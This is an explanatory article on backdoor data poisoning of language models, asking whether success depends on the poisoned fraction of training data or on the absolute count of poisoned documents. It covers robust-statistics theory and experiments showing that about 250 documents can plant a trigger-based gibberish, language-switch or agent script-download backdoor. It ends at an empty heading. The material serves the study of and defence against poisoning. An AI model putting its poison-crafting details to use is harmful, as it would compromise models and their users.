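# Contamination fractions and absolute poison counts in language-model backdoors

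## Backdoors in training data and the two ways to measure poison

Data poisoning is the placing of chosen examples in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable because their developers collect much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers measure the amount of poison either as a share of all the training data or as a number of poisoned documents. For a single dataset, either figure gives the other, but the distinction matters when judging whether a model with more training data is harder to poison. If a backdoor requires a fixed share of the data, an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, whereas if it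 requires a fixed number, the attacker needs no more for a large dataset than for a small one.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

A language model writes by predicting one token, which is a word or piece of a word, after another. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns grammar, facts and general skills by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, called a corpus. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on much smaller datasets, such as instructions paired with good answers or harmful requests paired with refusals. The stages after pretraining are collectively called post-training.

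Poison can enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue that pretraining is the more practical target for an outsider, because companies often check and curate their fine-tuning data by hand, while a pretraining corpus is too large to verify document by document. The attacker only needs to publish text where a web crawler will find it.

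*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example, in which the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents still continues ordinary text normally, but produces gibberish after the trigger. Given the first words of a scientific paper's introduction, one of the models wrote fluently about doses of immunosuppressant drugs. When the trigger was added to the same words, it produced a jumble of fragments in several languages. Researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor, because it makes the model useless wherever the trigger appears. It suits experiments because researchers can test for it directly after pretraining, whereas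 many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning, according to Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study.

Other backdoors do more damage, because they can make an assistant comply with requests it would normally refuse or repeat private text from its instructions. The trigger can also be ordinary text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, distinguish rare strings, which the attacker has to slip into the model's input, from ordinary ones, such as a file path containing a company's name, which may appear there without the attacker's help.

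The usual measure of whether a backdoor works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as the average score across a set of test inputs with the trigger added, where each output is scored between 0 (failure) and 1 (success). The scoring rule depends on the behaviour. For gibberish, Zhang and colleagues use perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a second language model assigns to the average token. They count a response as gibberish if its perplexity is above 100, which means the average token had a probability below 1%. For the same attack, Souly and colleagues don't classify each response. They report how much the trigger raises average perplexity and treat a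 rise of more than 50 as a success.

A broken model that answered every prompt with gibberish would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% without having a backdoor, so experimenters also test prompts without the trigger. The ASR also depends on how successes are counted. Hu and colleagues let the model try each prompt many times and record a success if any attempt works, which gives a rate at least as high as that for a single attempt.

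### Fraction and count

Let m be the number of poisoned documents in the training data and n the size of the whole dataset, poison included. The poison count is m. The contamination fraction is

ε = m / n

Theorists write the contamination fraction as epsilon, and experimenters usually call it the poisoning rate. Its numerator and denominator must be in the same unit. Because documents vary widely in length, pretraining researchers commonly count tokens, so the numerator is the number of poisoned documents, m, times their average length. In the gibberish experiments that average was 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens.

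Souly and colleagues trained their smallest model, with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 12 billion tokens, and their largest, with 13 billion parameters, on about 260 billion tokens. The same 250 poisoned documents make up 0.0035% of the first corpus and 0.00016% of the second. Adding clean data while the poison count stays the same is called dilution. To hold the fraction at 0.1%, an attacker would need about 7,100 such documents in the smaller corpus and about 155,000 in the larger. Production models train on much more data. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes a pretraining corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens.

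| Training corpus | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 12.5 trillion tokens | 0.0000034% | about 7.4 million |

In the last row, the 250 documents amount to one token in 30 million. Whether that is negligible or alarming depends on which measure determines a backdoor's success, the fraction of training data that is poisoned or the number of poisoned documents.

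Earlier studies mostly reported rates. Zhang and colleagues set their attacker's budget at 0.1% of pretraining data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. Fendley and colleagues, reviewing 65 papers, define an attack's efficiency in terms of the poisoning rate. Some studies did report counts. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed when models were fine-tuned to follow instructions.

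Reporting only one measure can hide the other. In one set of experiments, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, so their 100 poisoned examples were around 2% of the data, a huge fraction by pretraining standards. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish attack survived fine-tuning at a poisoning rate of only 0.001%. They had trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so that rate always meant one million poisoned tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 above. With n held constant, ε and m rise and fall together, so the result fits either measure equally well, and distinguishing them requires an experiment that varies n.

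### Why larger models get more data

If every model trained on the same amount of text, a fixed number of poisoned documents would make up the same fraction of the training data whatever the model's size. Until 2022, large models did train on roughly the same amount. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a poor use of computing power. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and asked which mix of model size and data gives the lowest loss (prediction error) for a fixed amount of computation. One of their three methods was to fit the loss L with a formula. With P for the number of parameters and n for the number of training tokens, it is

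L = E + A/Pᵅ + B/nᵝ

E is the part of the error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Training takes about 6Pn arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on less data, and the best choice balances the two terms. All three methods gave nearly the same result. The best P and the best n both grow roughly as the square root of the amount of computation, so doubling the model's size calls for doubling the data.

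To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the much larger Gopher with the same training compute. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal, or Chinchilla, training. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have also found that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate, though the best ratio seems to be lower for higher-quality data.

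For an attacker with a fixed number of documents, the consequence is easy to work out. Put n = 20P and 1,680 tokens per document, and the contamination fraction becomes

ε = 1,680m / 20P = 84m / P

If a model and its training data both grow tenfold while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the contamination fraction falls to a tenth. Training then takes about a hundred times as much compute.

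Developers now train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a small model trained for far longer than is compute-optimal is cheap to run afterwards. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) surveys 257 base models (models before fine-tuning). Among the dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. At 6,800 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters would train on about 4 trillion tokens, and the text of 250 poisoned documents would make up 0.00001% of those tokens.

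Only new clean text lowers the poisoned fraction, however, and some of that extra training consists of repeated passes over the same text, which the survey includes in its token totals. A developer who trains on the whole corpus twice also trains on the poison twice, so the fraction stays the same.

### The dilution argument

Put together, these facts suggest a reassuring argument:

1. An attacker can place only a limited number of documents in a training corpus.
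2. Training corpora grow as models get larger.
3. So the contamination fraction within the attacker's reach falls.
4. The harm that poisoning does depends on the contamination fraction.

Therefore larger training runs are safer from poisoning.

Souly and colleagues trace this reasoning to the habit of assuming that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is more text than an attacker could realistically supply, so the assumption implies that the practical risk shrinks as models grow.

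Premise 2 is well supported, at least across generations of models, but Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues use an earlier estimate that an attacker who times edits well could get malicious text into at least 6.5% of the copies of English Wikipedia that model developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so they calculate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole dataset through Wikipedia alone. The dataset held roughly 2 trillion tokens, so that limit is more than 5 billion tokens, over ten thousand times the 420,000 in the gibberish example.

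Such a limit may still be enough, because the argument needs only that the attacker's reach grow more slowly than the corpus. Wikipedia, for example, does not get longer when a developer wants ten times more data. But Souly and colleagues point out that a larger corpus draws on more of the web and so offers more places to plant poison. If the attacker's reach grew in proportion to n, the poisoned fraction would not fall and step 3 would fail. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a page into the training data, since someone with one guaranteed page could always make it longer.

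Premise 4 is the main one in dispute. It has precedent in robust statistics, where a standard measure of an estimator's resistance to bad data is its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It also fits how averages behave, since ten absurd values change the mean of a million numbers far less than the mean of a hundred. But experiments have to determine whether a backdoor behaves like an average, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. If the harm depends on m alone, a larger run is no safer, even if premises 1 to 3 are all true.

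Intermediate positions are also possible. Suppose the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is proportional to n^γ. Premise 4 in its plain form corresponds to γ = 1, where doubling the corpus doubles the poison required, and a pure count corresponds to γ = 0. With γ = ½, an attacker facing a corpus a hundred times larger would need ten times as many poisoned documents. This would give the defender some protection, but the increase would be only a tenth of what the contamination fraction would lead them to expect.

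## What a guarantee for a tolerable fraction promises

More than sixty years of work in statistics supports premise 4 of the dilution argument, that harm depends on the contamination fraction. Statisticians have proved how far an estimate can move when a fraction ε of the data is bad, and computer scientists have proved similar results for learning. A backdoor planted with 250 documents doesn't contradict these results, because they limit average error, which a backdoor barely changes. They also apply to learning methods designed to withstand bad data, and ordinary language-model training is not designed to do that.

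### Contaminated data

The usual model of bad data comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who set it out in 1964 in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted 1992). Suppose clean data come from a distribution P. The data that the statistician sees come from

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where Q can be any distribution at all. Each observation has probability 1 − ε of being clean and otherwise comes from Q. The statistician sees only the mixture and tries to estimate some feature of P, such as its centre.

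Huber's attacker adds bad data without looking at the clean sample. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define a stronger attacker, who inspects all n observations and replaces up to εn of them with anything. Someone who plants poisoned web pages falls between the two, because they can read much of the clean text but can't delete it. A guarantee against the stronger attacker also covers the other two.

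The simplest estimate of a centre is the mean. If m of the n observations are outliers at distance D from the true centre, they shift the mean by

mD / n = εD

Adding clean data reduces this shift as long as D stays the same, but Huber's model puts no limit on D. If the dataset becomes a hundred times larger, the attacker can undo the dilution by moving the same m outliers a hundred times further out.

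The median, or middle value, doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on which side of it the outliers lie and not on how far away they are. Suppose the clean data follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The worst case has every outlier far out on the same side, say the right. The median of the mixture is the point b with half of all the data to its left, and only clean data lie there, so

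(1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½, which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

Here Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution below b, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to its point. The table compares this shift with the shift in the mean, both in standard deviations.

| Contamination fraction | Mean, outliers at D = 1,000 | Mean, outliers at D = 1,000,000 | Median, outliers anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100,000 | at most 0.14 |
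| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | at most 0.013 |
| 0.00016% | 0.0016 | 1.6 | at most 0.000002 |

The last row uses 250 poisoned documents as a fraction of the training data for the largest model Souly and colleagues trained.

Loh (2025) proves in *Short course on robust statistics* that the median's worst-case error is the smallest available. From the same clean distribution, an attacker can produce two mixtures of identical shape, one centred at b and the other at −b. Any estimator (a rule for computing an estimate from data) whose answer shifts by the same amount as the data must give answers 2b apart on the two mixtures, so at least one answer is wrong by b or more.

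Although the median offers this protection, it needs about 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision on clean, normally distributed data. Huber's own estimators compromise between the two by treating observations near the centre as the mean does, but capping the influence of any observation beyond a chosen distance.

### Sensitivity and breakdown

An estimator's response to a very small amount of contamination is its influence function, which Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. Write T(P) for the estimate that a method gives on data from P, and δₓ for contamination placed entirely at the point x. Then

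IF(x) = the limit, as t shrinks to 0, of [T((1 − t)P + tδₓ) − T(P)] / t

The influence function of the mean is x minus the true mean, so its magnitude grows without limit as x moves away from the true mean. The median's influence function, for a standard normal distribution, is about 1.25 for every x above the centre and about −1.25 for every x below it.

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function. It is infinite for the mean and 1.25 for this median. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, shows that when ε is small, the worst shift is approximately ε times the gross-error sensitivity. For the median at 10% contamination, this approximation gives 0.125, while the exact value is 0.14. At 0.00016% contamination, the two agree to many decimal places.

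The breakdown point describes the other extreme, where contamination makes an estimate useless. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the simpler version for finite datasets to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. In that version, which *Breakdown and Groups* sets out, the breakdown point is k/n, where n is the number of observations and k is the fewest an attacker can alter to break the estimate. For the median, k is about half of n. For the mean, k is 1, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the dataset grows.

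A single outlier can move the mean arbitrarily far at any sample size, so the mean's breakdown point describes a count, although statisticians quote it as a fraction. Even in classical robust statistics, a fixed number of bad observations can defeat some methods no matter how much clean data there is.

A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee a small error. At 49% contamination, the median hasn't broken down, but it can be off by about two standard deviations.

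Dilution protects the median well. A fixed number m of outliers shifts it by at most about 1.25m/n, while chance variation in the clean data shifts it by about 1.25/√n. With 250 outliers, chance becomes the larger source of error once n exceeds 250², or 62,500. An attacker who wants to move the median by a set distance needs a number of outliers proportional to n, which is premise 4 with γ = 1.

### Estimating many quantities at once

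The median doesn't extend easily to machine learning, which involves many unknown quantities. If each observation has d coordinates, a defender could take the median of each one separately, but an error of about ε standard deviations in every coordinate adds up to a distance of about ε√d standard deviations. With a million coordinates and ε = 0.1%, that distance is one standard deviation.

Deleting outliers one by one doesn't solve the problem either. In d dimensions, a clean observation typically lies about √d from the centre, so a poisoned one at that distance looks ordinary. If all the poisoned observations lie in the same direction, they still shift the mean by about ε√d.

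*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) presents fast methods whose error does not grow with the dimension d. One of them uses the fact that observations which together shift the mean in some direction must also increase the spread of the data in that direction. The algorithm finds the direction with the most suspicious spread. If the spread is larger than clean data would produce, the algorithm discards observations far out along that direction and repeats the search. Otherwise, it returns the mean of the remaining observations.

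Their main theorem assumes that the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, and allows for the stronger kind of attacker, who can delete and replace observations. It requires at least about d²/ε² observations, where d is the number of dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because ε is only an upper limit on the contamination, someone with less data can assume a larger ε and accept a weaker bound.

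The theorem limits the error in the estimate of the whole clean distribution. Diakonikolas and colleagues measure this error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated distributions give to any event. The remaining error is at most a constant times ε · log(1/ε)^1.5, where ε is the contaminated fraction. For a fraction of 0.0000016, this bound is about 0.00008 times the constant.

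No amount of extra data at the same contamination fraction would bring this error to zero. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why using the example of two Gaussian distributions whose centres are about ε apart. An attacker can add different noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and then no one could tell, even with infinite data, which Gaussian was the original.

The unavoidable error depends on what the defender can assume about the clean data. If the data is Gaussian with known spread, the error is about ε. If the defender knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the error is about σ√ε. At ε = 0.0000016 and σ = 1, the error is nearly 800 times larger under the weaker assumption.

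### A certified bound for classifiers

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the damage that poisoning can do to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker knows the n clean training examples and the defender's algorithm, and adds εn poisoned examples. The paper measures the poison against the clean data alone, so its "30%" is a contamination fraction of 23%.

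The defender first discards every example outside a permitted region, for instance those too far from the centre of their class. The defender then trains on the rest by minimising a convex loss, a measure of error whose graph is bowl-shaped, so that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. For a fixed permitted region, the average test loss is then approximately no more than

the minimum over θ of [clean loss(θ) + ε × worst loss(θ)]

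Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the clean loss is the average over the clean training examples, and the worst loss is the largest loss on any single example in the permitted region. The formula expresses the dilution argument, because the poison enters only through the last term, which shrinks as clean data grows.

The word "approximately" reflects the assumptions that the training set is large enough for average loss on it to match average loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that strongly affect the model.

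The amount of poison a classifier tolerated varied greatly between datasets. In the first tests, the defender knew the true centre of each class. With 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and at most 10% for telling photographs of dogs from fish. When the task was to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative, adding 3% poison (750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 clean ones) raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained tens of thousands of distinct words, many irrelevant to the task, which gave the attacker far more room inside the permitted region.

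A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, which lets the attacker shift the centres and the permitted region with them. As a result, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. At 5% poison or less, the digits remained safe.

All these figures concern the average over ordinary test inputs. Steinhardt and colleagues leave out attacks aimed at particular inputs, and they note that their upper bounds don't hold for non-convex losses, the kind neural networks have.

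### The limit for any learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much poison any learning algorithm could tolerate. The learner tries to recover a yes-or-no rule from examples. Each example has probability ε of coming from an adversary, who knows the true rule and the state of the learner, and otherwise comes from the true distribution. Kearns and Li proved that a learner can guarantee an error below e only if

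ε < e / (1 + e)

A learner can guarantee an error of at most 10% only if less than 9.1% of its training examples are malicious. In general, if a fraction ε of the examples is malicious, no learner can guarantee an error much below ε. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that this limit holds however many examples the learner has.

The proof uses two rules that agree on common inputs but disagree on two rare ones, u and w. Under the first rule u is a "yes" and w a "no", and under the second it is the other way round. Suppose the learner asks for "yes" examples:

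1. If the first rule is true, a genuine example is u with probability e and a common input otherwise. The adversary always supplies w. The learner therefore sees u at rate (1 − ε)e and w at rate ε.
2. If the second rule is true, a genuine example is w with probability e, and the adversary always supplies u. The two rates swap.
3. When ε = (1 − ε)e, which is the same as ε = e/(1 + e), the two rates are equal. The learner sees exactly the same mixture in both cases and can only guess.

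The adversary does the same with the "no" examples. A wrong guess means that the learner misclassifies inputs with probability e.

Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate than adversarial ones because they are spread across all the data, whereas an adversary can aim every bad example at the same rare input. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many algorithms can reach arbitrarily high accuracy even when labels flip at random, as long as the flipping rate stays some fixed distance below one half.

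Kearns and Li also prove that if the contaminated fraction ε is below e/4, a learner can reach error e by choosing a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible in a large enough sample. This assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers, and that test inputs come from the same distribution as the clean training data. Finding such a rule may take impractically long. The guarantee limits the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh input to about 4ε.

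### Whether the backdoor findings refute the theorems

The poisoned fraction for Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.0000016, is far below any limit above. If Kearns and Li's positive result applied to language models, it would guarantee an error of at most about 0.0000064, or about six wrong answers in a million. A model with a working backdoor could meet that guarantee. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the model fails on exactly those prompts, its average error is one in a million.

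Kearns and Li write that a learner can "ignore" examples that are very unlikely to turn up in training, because they add a negligible amount of error. That makes sense when the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. But an attacker who has planted a trigger can type it into as many prompts as they like, so inputs that were rare in training can be common in use.

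The findings wouldn't conflict with the theorems even if the poison had ruined the model's ordinary writing, because the guarantees cover particular robust methods, such as the median, the filtering algorithm or a convex classifier with outlier removal. Developers instead pretrain language models by gradient descent, adjusting the parameters step by step to make the training text more probable. In statistical terms, the aim is maximum likelihood. Diakonikolas and colleagues give maximum likelihood as an example of a non-robust method, because its estimate of a Gaussian's centre is the mean. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that when a defender trains on unfiltered data, a single poisoned example can in some cases change the model arbitrarily.

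This means that none of these guarantees applies to a language model's training. It doesn't show that one document could ruin the model, because a language model is much more complicated than a mean.

Closing either gap alone would not be enough. A developer with a robust training method for language models, and a proof that average error stays near ε, could still get a model that fails on every triggered prompt. And measuring error on triggered prompts gives no guarantee if the training method has no proven error bound.

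Premise 4 of the dilution argument is therefore sound when "harm" means the average error of a robust learner. The theorems don't establish the premise for backdoors, but they also don't establish that a fixed number of documents will always be enough.

### Measuring error on triggered inputs

A defender of fraction guarantees could reply that the problem lies only in the choice of test inputs. The mathematics does not require them to be ordinary prompts. If the error were measured on triggered prompts, the same kind of theorem would cover backdoors.

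For common triggers, the existing guarantees would already be useful if they applied to the training method. If a share q of ordinary inputs contains the trigger and the average error is at most e, then the error on triggered inputs is at most e/q. With e = 0.0000064 and a trigger found in one input in a thousand, the model can fail on at most 0.64% of triggered inputs. Adding clean data lowers this limit, because e falls with the contamination fraction while q stays the same. But for a trigger found in one input in a million, the formula gives 640%, which sets no limit because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

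To cover a rare trigger, the theorem would have to treat triggered inputs as a learning problem of their own. The fraction that matters is then the poisoned share of the training examples that contain the trigger. With m poisoned examples and k clean ones, that share is m/(m + k), and Kearns and Li's limit becomes

m / (m + k) < e / (1 + e), which simplifies to k > m / e

To guarantee an error below 10% on triggered inputs against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need more than 2,500 clean documents that contain the trigger and show the correct behaviour. Kearns and Li's positive result would need more than 9,750, because it requires the poisoned share of documents containing the trigger to be below e/4, which is 2.5% here. If the attacker has invented the trigger, no clean documents contain it, and the poisoned share is 100% however much other clean text is in the corpus.

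The developer also doesn't know which trigger the attacker chose, so a guarantee would have to meet this condition for every string an attacker might use. No corpus contains thousands of clean examples of every possible string.

The alternative is to assume that clean text without the trigger provides evidence about text with it. The Gaussian theorem uses an assumption of this kind. The mean and covariance (the spread of the data in each direction) determine the whole Gaussian distribution, so every clean observation helps to estimate all of it. For a language model, the corresponding assumption might be that adding a meaningless string to a prompt should not change the answer.

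A training method would then have to enforce that assumption, and someone would have to decide which strings it covers. It can't cover every string, because adding a single word such as "not" should often change the answer. The choice is hardest when the trigger is ordinary text, such as the file paths that Hu and colleagues describe, because the right answer may depend on that text.

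## Experiments that fix the number of poisoned documents

The theorems leave open whether a backdoor needs a fixed fraction of the training data or a fixed number of documents, so only experiments can settle it. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models from scratch, resuming the pretraining of an existing model, and fine-tuning. In all three settings, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. However, their backdoors were simple, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. In 2026, other researchers tried harder backdoors and found that 250 documents or examples were not enough.

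### What an experiment has to vary

Suppose a researcher trains several models on 10,000 examples each, poisons between 10 and 500 of the examples in each set, and finds that the backdoor starts to work at 100. Since 100 examples is also 1% of the data, the researcher can't tell from this result whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their fraction.

Suppose a backdoor starts to work at 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000. To find out whether the count or the fraction matters, the researcher has to repeat the experiment with a different dataset size. With 100,000 examples, the threshold should stay at 100 if the count matters and rise to 1,000 if the fraction does. The most informative run puts 100 poisoned examples in the larger dataset, because the backdoor should work there only if the count matters.

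Many studies report results for only one dataset size. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), on backdoors that respond to input length, reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 91% with 90 poisoned samples and near 100% once about 5% of the data is poisoned. Both figures come from a single curve, so they fit either hypothesis. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compares models at the same point in pretraining and finds that perplexity on clean text rises as a power of the poisoning rate. Because these models have trained on the same number of tokens, the same power law would also hold for the number of poisoned tokens. The paper also measures average performance on ordinary text without a trigger, rather than backdoor success.

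Hu and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes an agent (a model that runs commands on a user's computer) download and run the attacker's script. In their main experiments, they kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens, as Zhang and colleagues had. Because the number of poisoned documents and the corpus size were both fixed, they could isolate the effect of model size. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their strongest attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 93% for one with 4 billion.

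When an experiment gives larger models more data, as compute-optimal training does, the extra clean data might weaken a backdoor while the extra parameters strengthen it, and the two effects could cancel out. To rule this out, some runs must vary the amount of clean data while keeping the model size fixed.

### Pretraining from scratch

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount, which varied the clean data at a fixed model size. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each of these 24 configurations with three random seeds, making 72 models.

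The backdoor was the gibberish one triggered by SUDO. To test it, the researchers took 300 text excerpts that the models had not seen in training, and had each model continue them with and without the trigger. They then measured the perplexity of the continuations:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here T is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it.

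The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by at least 50, the level at which they judged the text to be noticeably degraded. In graphs published by Anthropic, the 2-billion-parameter models had a perplexity of about 10 to 30 without the trigger, so for them a rise of 50 makes a typical token about three to six times less probable.

None of the models trained with 100 poisoned documents acquired a reliable backdoor. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The table gives approximate values from Anthropic's graphs for the compute-optimal runs with 250 documents.

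| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Share of training done when perplexity starts to rise | Rise at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

From the top row to the bottom, the poisoned share falls by a factor of more than 20, yet the backdoor does not weaken. The smallest model had the largest share of poison but acquired its backdoor last and most weakly, the opposite of what we would expect if clean data diluted the poison. With 500 poisoned documents, the four model sizes gave similar results. In all of them, perplexity with the trigger rose steeply between about 25% and 55% of the way through training and ended 355 to 460 higher than without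 it.

No single threshold for the poisoned fraction separates the failed attacks from the successful ones, but a threshold between 100 and 250 documents does. In the 600-million-parameter model, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in half the usual data (0.0028% of tokens) and succeeded with 250 in double the usual data (0.0018%). The 2-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with a failure at 0.0008% and a success at 0.0005%. Across model sizes, the attack on the largest model succeeded with one-seventeenth of the fraction that failed on the smallest corpus.

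The timing of the backdoor supports the same conclusion. Halfway through training, two models have each seen about half of their poisoned documents, but the one with the larger corpus has seen far more clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also plotted perplexity against the number of poisoned documents seen so far. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the corpus held 250 or 500, even though a model with 500 reaches that number after half as much clean text. In the 600-million-parameter model, it climbed between about 150 and 250 documents for all three corpus sizes.

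The "near-constant" number of documents in the paper's title could still grow somewhat with corpus size. The researchers tried only three counts, so the number needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 for both the smallest and the largest corpus. It could therefore have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the corpus grew 43-fold. If the number needed is proportional to n^γ, where n is the corpus size, γ is below about 0.24, whereas the fraction hypothesis requires γ = 1. If the same curve continued to the 12.5 trillion tokens of Motif 3, an attack that needs 250 documents at 260 billion tokens would need at most about 640.

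That limit applies when models grow along with their data. At a fixed model size, the corpora differed only fourfold, and the same reasoning puts γ below about 0.66. The final results alone therefore don't rule out some dilution that larger models offset. Even the runs with doubled data used only 40 tokens per parameter, while many current models train on hundreds or thousands. None of these runs closely resembles a small model trained on trillions of tokens, which gets the extra clean data without the extra parameters.

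### Resuming the training of Pythia

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers also published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at different points in its training. The researchers could resume the original training from a checkpoint, which takes much less computation than starting from scratch. They used the version with 6.9 billion parameters and resumed about halfway, after 71,000 of its 143,000 batches. A batch is the group of texts that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, and here it held 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each.

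This backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger phrase of three Latin-sounding words. To make a poisoned text, the researchers inserted the phrase at a random point in ordinary English and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. The model therefore had to learn to produce coherent text in another language, whereas the gibberish backdoor only required incoherent output.

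The researchers chose a language switch partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, since a model that has had no safety training tends to continue harmful text even without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of triggered prompts on which the model changed language.

The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and kept the number of training steps fixed. (The paper gives that number as 100 in one place and 300 in another.) Comparing only the finished models would be another design in which count and rate move together. But the researchers also tested the models at many points during each run, and within a run the count grows while the rate stays roughly constant. A run at 0.1% takes 50 times as many steps as a run at 5% to reach the same number of poisoned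 texts, so by then the model has trained on about 50 times as much new clean text.

The success curves for runs at different poisoning rates largely overlapped when plotted against the number of poisoned texts seen, whereas they would have been separate if the rate determined success. Runs with a high concentration of poisoned texts in individual batches were the main exception, as they needed somewhat more of them.

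However, even 300 steps of new clean text would add only 0.4% to the 71,000 batches Pythia had already been trained on. To vary the amount of earlier clean data, Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, or roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens. They trained each on ten fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Every checkpoint had a high ASR after four poisoned batches, so four times as much earlier clean training gave no visible resistance.

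In the Pythia runs at different rates, clean data came between the poisoned texts, and in the Pythia checkpoint runs it came before them. Neither experiment diluted the poison as much as the runs from scratch, where a few hundred documents were spread over billions of tokens. Four poisoned batches contain 4,096 texts, many more than the 250 documents of the gibberish attack, although the researchers did not design this experiment to find the smallest number that works.

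### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

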